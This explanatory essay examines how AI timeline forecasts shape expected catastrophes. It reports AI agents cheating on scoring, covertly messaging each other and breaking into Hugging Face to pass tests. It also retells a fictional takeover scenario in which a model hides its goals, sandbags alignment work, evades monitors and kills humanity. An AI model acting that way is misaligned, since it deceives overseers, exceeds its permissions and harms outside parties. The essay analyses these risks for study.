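# How AI timelines change which catastrophes are most likely

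## What does a scenario assume when it assumes an AI timeline?

An AI timeline is a belief, or a working assumption, about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Researchers who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI disagree about timelines by decades, and those with different timelines tend to expect different catastrophes. Authors who expect very capable AI within a few years mostly write about sudden disasters, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humans (misaligned takeover) or a handful of people use AI to seize power. Those who expect it decades from now mostly write about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

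Both groups pay special attention to the point at which AI can do AI research without human help. AI systems could then improve AI systems, which might lead to a rapid growth in capability that researchers call an intelligence explosion. The result could be superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period from automated AI research to superintelligence, and it might last weeks or decades. Timeline and takeoff speed are separate guesses, so someone can expect automated AI research in 2028 and superintelligence fifteen years later, or automated AI research in 2045 and superintelligence within a month.

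Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described it in a podcast interview as the problem of making a mind that is smarter than you and shares your values (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He thinks solving it takes years, partly because some failures are hard to detect. A clever system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer had to, so ordinary testing would miss the fault.

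A scenario is a dated story about how AI development could go. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's group published in 2025. Its co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to come true, but detail gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even when the particular story is unlikely. When the team started writing, the timing of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave even odds.

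### What comes with the date

Suppose two authors tell the same story about a company whose AI learns to do AI research, but one sets it in 2027 and the other in 2045. The first can take most of the background from today's news, while the second has to make up which country leads, how governments treat AI, how many chips exist, and whether anyone still builds AI the way companies do now.

In a rough research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research organisation Forethought compared short, medium and long timelines, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought wanted to know where money and effort would do the most good, which depends on the timeline. A programme to recruit high-school students, for example, helps in the medium and long timelines but hardly at all in the short one. The comparison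 sets aside how likely each date is.

| | Short (2027) | Medium (2035) | Long (2045) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's front-running US companies | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China; possibly newer companies or a government project | China and the US about equally likely |
| Paradigm (basic method of building AI) | Especially likely to be the current one | The current one may have hit its limits, with a brief slump, or progress may have been steady but slower | Left open |
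| Diffusion (spread of existing AI) | Limited outside the software industry | A decade of spread through the economy and society | Long and deep integration |
| Governments | No major US investment in safety research and no binding international agreement | More used to AI and probably better at adopting it | More time to notice the risk of takeover and pay for work against it; state control of AI projects more likely |
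| AI safety community | Fairly rich, with too little time to spend most of its money | About eight more years of research and growth than in 2027 | Nearly two decades more, but perhaps few good uses for the money |
| Main driver of takeoff | Probably software | Chip production more likely to matter than in 2027 | Chip production more likely still |
| Speed of takeoff | Rapid | Probably slower | Probably slower again, perhaps with a long period of human-level AI labour |

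Each row is a separate forecast, and most could be wrong even if the date is right. For example, a frightening accident could make governments attentive by 2027, or regulation could keep AI out of hospitals and ministries until 2045. So when a scenario set in 2045 ends differently from one set in 2027, the difference may be due more to one of these assumptions than to the date.

The rows also affect the danger in different directions. More years allow more alignment research, and Forethought estimates how much the resources behind it could grow. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. Compounded over the eight years between the short and medium cases, that growth would multiply its resources by between two and six; over eighteen years, it would multiply them by between about five and a half and more than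 fifty. Forethought acknowledges that movements also fizzle out or drift. Kokotajlo puts less weight on calendar time alone. He told Rodriguez that even a decade probably would not be enough if only humans did the research, whereas vast numbers of fast, aligned AI researchers might finish in a few years. In his view, the extra years help most if they include a period when people can use trustworthy AI for the research.

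The difference in the paradigm row could reduce the benefit of the extra research. Companies currently build AI by pretraining large neural networks on human text and then training them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Forethought suggests that this method might be unusually safe, because a system trained on human writing already understands a lot about human values before anyone tries to instil them. A hypothetical AI that learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as *StarCraft* would, it argues, have much less of this understanding to build on. If a scenario author moves the date to 2045, researchers have more time, but AI may by then be a different kind from the one they studied.

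### Why AI might arrive late

A scenario that assumes a late date must also assume a cause for the delay. Technical difficulty, a deliberate slowdown, or a disruption such as war could each delay automated AI research until 2045, and each would result in a very different world.

Technical difficulty is the cause that best fits Forethought's table. If each improvement in AI is hard, expensive or slow to find, that difficulty both delays arrival and slows takeoff. In the meantime, investors may lose patience, today's leading companies may fall behind, and existing AI has decades to spread.

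In a deliberate slowdown, people may already know how to go faster but choose not to. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the US and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Governments in such a world must know about AI, because they negotiated the delay. Kokotajlo points out that the world's stock of chips keeps growing, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times more computing power than if nobody had paused. Researchers use the term "overhang" for accumulated chips or unused techniques that would let capability jump once someone put them to use.

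War could delay AI by destroying chip factories or cutting off investment. Such a delay wouldn't necessarily bring progress on alignment, and the stock of chips might shrink. Forethought treats great-power war mainly as a risk that accumulates the longer AI takes to arrive, and adds that even a catastrophe humanity survived could leave the world less democratic and less cooperative. If war delayed AI until 2045, the world would have few of the advantages in the right-hand column of the table.

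The common claim that society will have time to prepare if AI arrives late therefore depends on the cause of the delay. The claim is fairly safe if AI is late because it is technically difficult to build. If the cause is an agreed slowdown, the claim depends on whether the agreement lasts and what people do with the time. If the cause is war, there is little reason to believe it.

### Share of risk and level of risk

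A scenario's catastrophe mechanism is the causal route by which it reaches disaster. For a given timeline, the dominant mechanism is the one with the largest share of the probability of catastrophe. Dominance describes only this share, though it is easy to misread as a measure of danger. The following example uses invented numbers, treats its two outcomes as mutually exclusive, and ignores all others.

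| Invented example | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misaligned takeover | 20% | 4% |
| Probability of gradual disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of either catastrophe | 25% | 9% |
| Gradual disempowerment's share | 20% | 56% |

Takeover is the most likely catastrophe when AI arrives early, and gradual disempowerment is the most likely when it arrives late. The probability of gradual disempowerment is exactly the same in both columns. Its share of the total risk is larger in the late column because takeover is less likely there, and the late world is much safer overall.

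If the late column instead had 20% for takeover and 25% for gradual disempowerment, gradual disempowerment's share of the total would still be 56%, but the chance of catastrophe would be 45%, making the late world more dangerous than the early one. Calling gradual disempowerment "the" danger of long timelines doesn't distinguish between these two versions of the late world. Forethought leans toward the safer version, at least for takeover, because it thinks takeover risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

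### Where the forecasts stand

As of late 2026, published forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of the events people forecast: a system with particular capabilities, AI that runs AI research without human involvement, a point of no return after which human decisions stop mattering, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. These events could be years apart.

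The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by the staffing choices an AI company would make. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is the group's closest milestone to Forethought's full automation of AI research. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

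The group's forecasts then changed sharply. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November dates likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These forecasts therefore estimate only technical difficulty. Members of the group could consistently believe that automated research is technically a year away and that governments will delay it until 2040.

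The largest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

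The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with widely varying definitions. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the Institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, the median year is 2047. Both years leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Interpolating with that chance included puts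 the year by which experts see even odds of AGI roughly in the late 2050s.

A company could automate its own research long before any system met this definition, and a system it kept for internal use would not count. The Institute's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, though the difference in milestones is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

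Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, fall in between. On Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), their median in October 2025 was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2028 to 2045. The Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from March 2026 gives September 2032. These forecasts are for yet another milestone. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the question, lists criteria that include a single unified system reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate science.

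The Institute's survey closed in May, and the later of these two Metaculus readings is from March, so neither takes account of METR's report. That may explain some of the gap between them and the AI Futures Project. But the report did not persuade everyone. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much weaker systems than popular extrapolations imply. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

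Past accuracy gives some reason to discount the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. But these were short-range predictions, and we can't infer from someone's error about 2026 how wrong they are about 2050.

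## Does the evidence of 2026 fit what short-timeline scenarios assume?

If automated AI research arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, it will arrive in a world much like that of late 2026. Early-arrival scenarios usually assume that researchers have made little progress on alignment, so AI systems may have the wrong goals, and that the public and governments pay little attention, so nobody makes the companies slow down. They also usually assume that the AI is a scaled-up version of what companies already build, so nobody has to wait for a new invention.

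When Forethought published its comparison of timelines in January 2026, it expected the world in 2027 to look fairly similar to how it looked then. The rest of 2026 is a partial test of that expectation.

### What automated alignment research achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI did alignment research. The researchers built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them retrain other models to behave better. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored).

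Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and get back a score. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the retrained model had closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as half. They took the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method scored above zero only if it improved the result on every test. They rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, and they didn't allow the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

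For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the best agent method beat those ideas on all seven. The agents took about six hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

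The experiment is early evidence that AI can do some of the alignment research that Kokotajlo hopes to hand over to it. The agents also cost only about $4 an hour each, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to what a short timeline would require. Forethought thinks the most viable ways to prevent takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the retrained version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, so the test is weak evidence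 about whether a model could do the same for a far more capable successor. The audit also covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

The result covers only known failures, which is the main reason not to extend it to superintelligence. A stronger system may fail in ways nobody has written a test for, and then the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, though they note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid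 detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if AIs doing alignment research never cheated or sabotaged anything. Much of this research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. AIs could make systematic errors on such tasks that neither they nor humans notice, and a company would then be confident that its next system was aligned when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks that a program can score, so their experiment provides no evidence about hard-to-check tasks.

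### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages inside OpenAI's systems. They shared methods of reaching the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

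The agents were mainly looking for ways to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes their behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, so the attack gained them nothing. One agent reasoned that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal.

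Reward hacking is one of the ten failures in the Anthropic experiment, and the agents there reduced it in a small model within 48 hours. The reward hacking in July involved many agents cooperating for days, which is much harder to capture in a test that takes minutes. OpenAI also found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had then reinforced some of the probing, which made the problem worse, and nobody at the company understood what was happening until after the attack.

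Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An agent left the first message on May 12, and an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those observations meant. Short-timeline scenarios often assume that a company will overlook evidence because it is busy, and in this respect they look realistic.

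Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says the break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt but lacked two important escalations: the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take control. Treating it as a small takeover attempt would therefore be a mistake. Christiano co-invented a standard method for training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. The agents were also clumsy and sometimes blocked each other's work. A much stronger system might have the same habits without the clumsiness, but we cannot tell from this incident whether it would also develop an ambition to take control.

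According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the training in May and June, when the behaviour developed.

OpenAI reconstructed much of that account from its models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. This source may become less useful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issued around the start of December, says models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor" as they have grown more capable. The statement includes no measurement, so we can't tell how quickly monitoring is getting harder. If the trend continues, a company could have a similar incident with a stronger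 model and understand less of it afterwards.

Christiano says that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. The Anthropic results suggest that the outlook is somewhat better for failures researchers can already measure. The assumption of little alignment progress is therefore too simple for 2026. Researchers can reduce many familiar failures in today's models with few resources, but there's no good evidence that they could make a much stronger system safe by the end of 2027.

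### Awareness without binding limits

The evidence fits the assumption of low public awareness much less well. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans told pollsters in September that AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in a November midterm exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These figures do not measure fear of an AI takeover. Someone can vote against a data centre solely because it uses a lot of electricity and water.

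Companies have acted too. OpenAI delayed training runs after the break-in, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says this came at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and fear that rivals are still training gives it a reason to.

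The US government's main response has been an accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and says the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened in July. None of these milestones limits how capable a model may become.

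Diplomacy has moved at a similar pace. The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods of testing models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the US opposed global regulation that could control or constrain the technology,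 according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Forethought's expectation that there would be no binding international agreement by 2027 still looks sound.

Congress could impose binding limits, and some members want to. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals that are more detailed, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let CAISI, a federal AI agency, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

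Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, most of its provisions would begin in July 2028. By then, under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AI would have been able to replace human researchers for at least six months.

An AI bill may not become law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks one could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and, by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, at least 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to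 override, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more success with narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and stricter export controls on chips.

Some rules already bind the companies. California passed a law on transparency in frontier AI in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing it will matter well beyond California. Federal officials may also have more control over releases than the word "voluntary" suggests. One of the three bills would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the White House can change an informal practice at any time, and control over releases would not cover a model like the one behind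 the July break-in, which was never up for release.

The evidence up to December therefore fits quite well with an early-arrival scenario in which many people notice the danger but binding limits on development come too late. It no longer fits one in which nobody notices. The difference matters because, with the public alarmed and a bill half-written, another serious incident could lead to rules much faster than it could have a year earlier.

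### Effects before adoption

Forethought also expected adoption outside software to be limited in 2027. Public anger about AI does not measure adoption, because people can oppose a data centre or worry about a cyberattack they read about while their own employer hardly uses AI.

Limited adoption also gives less protection than it seems to. A model that had no customers attacked Hugging Face. In December, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hashim and colleagues report, although the White House said that the companies' discoveries did not present an immediate and widespread threat. In both cases, work inside AI companies affected outsiders without requiring wider adoption. Slow adoption makes gradual disempowerment less likely in the short run, because people are unlikely to lose their place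 in the economy to systems that few organisations use. It does much less to prevent a sudden takeover that begins inside an AI company.

### Whether current methods are enough

The assumption that early AI would come from the current paradigm follows partly from the date. If AI research is to be fully automated by the end of 2027, there is very little time to invent a different method, make it work and scale it up. It is still unclear whether current methods can automate AI research at all.

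Christiano thinks AI capabilities will probably grow much faster within the next year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic supports this view, while Naam's reading of company data counts against it.

In the Anthropic experiment, AI agents carried out the whole cycle of proposing, coding and testing methods on their own, and they did as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human's idea. But they stayed close to published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach that built on an earlier paper, and for power seeking, 95% used a single standard family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues took away the agents' survey of the literature, the best result on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, though they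 ran each version only once. When they accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy in the later audit of behaviour.

These results come from fast, cheap engineering with known techniques, on problems where an attempt can be scored within an hour. If most AI progress comes from this kind of work, current methods may be enough to automate it. But if progress depends on rare new ideas, or on experiments that take weeks and have no clear score, these results don't show that AI can do the research without people.

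OpenAI's proposal for limiting superintelligence suggests that the company expects the next few capability thresholds to apply to AI of the current kind. OpenAI wants standards with such thresholds, and considers perplexity the most promising basis for them when used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p*. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI says that standards must accommodate different technical approaches, but perplexity only makes sense for AI that predicts text, as today's models learn to do in pretraining.

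So the assumption about the paradigm is still plausible, but nobody has yet shown that current methods are enough. Forethought suggests that the current paradigm might be unusually safe, but its reasoning depends on pretraining. The trouble in July developed during reinforcement learning, and Christiano blames current training for producing models that pursue high scores. If companies scale up mainly by adding more reinforcement learning, they could stay within the current paradigm and still lose some of the safety that pretraining provides.

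## Why is takeover by misaligned AI the central danger when arrival is early?

The "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes where more reinforcement learning could lead. When it was published in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI of this kind, though their medians were somewhat later. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models, each helping to build the next. Humans lose control at the end of 2027, and the AI kills them in 2030.

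| Model | In use from | Copies | Speed of algorithmic progress | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | 3 times normal | Mostly aligned, but tends to flatter |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 4 times, then 10 times by June | Dishonest where nobody can check, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | About 50 times | Works against the company |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | Not stated | Loyal to Agent-4 |

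Algorithmic progress means better training methods rather than more chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that it makes up about half of all AI progress. Chip supply doesn't grow any faster in the story, so the tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress in June makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

We can see how much of this depends on the date by asking, at each step, what would change if OpenBrain reached it in 2037.

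### Automated coding and research

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Agent-3 becomes a better programmer than any human in March 2027. OpenBrain doesn't sell it at first and uses it to improve AI, so the company automates its own work before most other industries have changed much. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. Ten more years would weaken the premise that AI companies automate their own work first, but not remove it. By 2037 other industries would probably have adopted far more AI, and outsiders would have a better idea of what it can do, but companies would still want to automate research early because it speeds up everything else they do.

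Agent-3 also stops reasoning in English. Today's models reason by writing text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. Agent-3 instead feeds its internal vectors back into itself. These could carry over a thousand times more information than tokens, but people can't read them. The AI Futures Project guessed that this method would become worthwhile by about April 2027. Companies would want the efficiency gain in any year, so a later date doesn't remove this premise either. If the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, the AI Futures Project expects misalignment to be much easier to notice, and says its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

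In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human by September 2027, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. This assumes a fast takeoff, which is a separate guess from the arrival date. But the date still matters, because a takeoff this fast leaves hardly any time for human research on alignment, so almost everything depends on what researchers learned beforehand. If AI arrived ten years later, they would have more time to learn before takeoff began.

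### A model that hides its goals

OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the process can't distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-4 therefore learns to look honest. It ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down.

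Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 as long as it seems aligned. It does most of its work properly, but it holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it and on capabilities research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it. OpenBrain notices when adding random noise, which normally makes a model worse, makes Agent-4 better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to fail. Probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activity, also show that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But probes give false alarms, and nobody can read its goals directly.

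Of the argument's premises, the immaturity of tools for inspecting AI is the one that ten more years could most plausibly remove. With better tools, the safety team in the story might have had proof instead of suspicion. It's hard to say whether a decade of human work would be enough to build them. Agent-4 does learn to understand its own mind, but it uses 300,000 copies that each work at 60 times human speed. In one month, those copies do as much work as one person would in 1.5 million years. Ten thousand human researchers would need 150 years to match that, although much of the AI's work might be redundant.

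### The vote to continue

A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government joins the company on an oversight committee. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. But DeepCent is only two months behind, partly because China stole Agent-2 in February. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control.

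If AI arrives early, the leader is more likely to have a narrow lead, poor protection against theft by foreign governments, and no agreement with its rivals. Ten years would be long enough to improve security and to work out how two countries could verify a pause, though they might still not want one. In the story, China offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause, and the US refuses because it is winning, which a later date wouldn't necessarily change.

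The assumption of a single leading US company also looks doubtful. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies were close together at the beginning of 2026. In its scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors a month behind. A company in that position could lose its lead by pausing for a month, even if China had no AI programme.

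### Handover and killing

Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary office politics and lobbying, which it does better than any human. The AI Futures Project deliberately does not assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice, and after December 2027 humans have no plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that it needs new weapons against China, while Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. By the end of the year, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month.

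In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The public sees a peace deal, but the AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals. In mid-2030 it finds that humans are in the way of its expansion and kills them with biological weapons.

More time could affect the handover in either direction. Officials with ten more years of experience might be more careful about AI advice, or they might already depend on it so heavily that there is little left to hand over. The killing follows from AI controlling the economy and the military and having goals that leave no place for humans, which doesn't require an early date. Readers can doubt that the killing would follow and still accept that a takeover has happened, since humans in the story lose control two and a half years before they die.

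In the AI 2027 scenario, an early date matters most in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain has reason to be suspicious but has no proof and little time to investigate.

### Why months may not be enough

In July 2026, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why AI companies couldn't just keep fixing problems as they came up, as OpenAI presumably would after the Hugging Face break-in (Rodriguez and Cox). Kokotajlo began his answer by saying that engineers usually improve a product by seeing it fail and trying again, but they can't see the failure while an AI conceals its goals.

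He also expects delays to add up. There may be several paradigm changes before superintelligence, each with several training runs, and developers may have to halt more than once or start again with a different design. A company that halted three times for four months each would reach superintelligence a year later than it could have, whereas OpenBrain's lead in the story is two months.

Safety measures also take extra time or resources, even when they work. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. If a safer training method needs more computing power, the training run may take longer. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

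These are good reasons to expect alignment to take longer than a few months, but they don't establish how much longer. Part of Kokotajlo's case is simply that most hard things take more than three months, which is a sensible starting point but leaves open whether two years would be enough.

A short takeoff also leaves little time to use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. In *AI 2027*, humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 help monitor it and later has Agent-3 monitor Agent-4. Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3, and Agent-5 two months after that. The company has less time to establish that each monitor is trustworthy, while the gap in ability between the monitor and the monitored model grows. By the autumn, Agent-3 can't interpret Agent-4's internal language, and Agent-4 is in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

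The Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained a slightly stronger model took only about 60 hours, so retraining may be quick. Checking whether it worked could take much longer, especially if the stronger model can tell when it is being tested.

Very fast AI researchers could speed up alignment research too, but only if people can trust their work. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz, who gives later dates, has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

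A hidden failure would do limited damage if AI remained fairly weak, but in a fast takeoff AI would not stay weak for long. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects that AI systems that had been through the feedback loop behind such a takeoff could very easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict, according to Mother Jones. In a short-timeline scenario, AI becomes strong enough to take over at about the same time as it becomes too clever for its makers to check, so the scenario tends to end in takeover rather than a series of accidents.

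### Bounded misalignment

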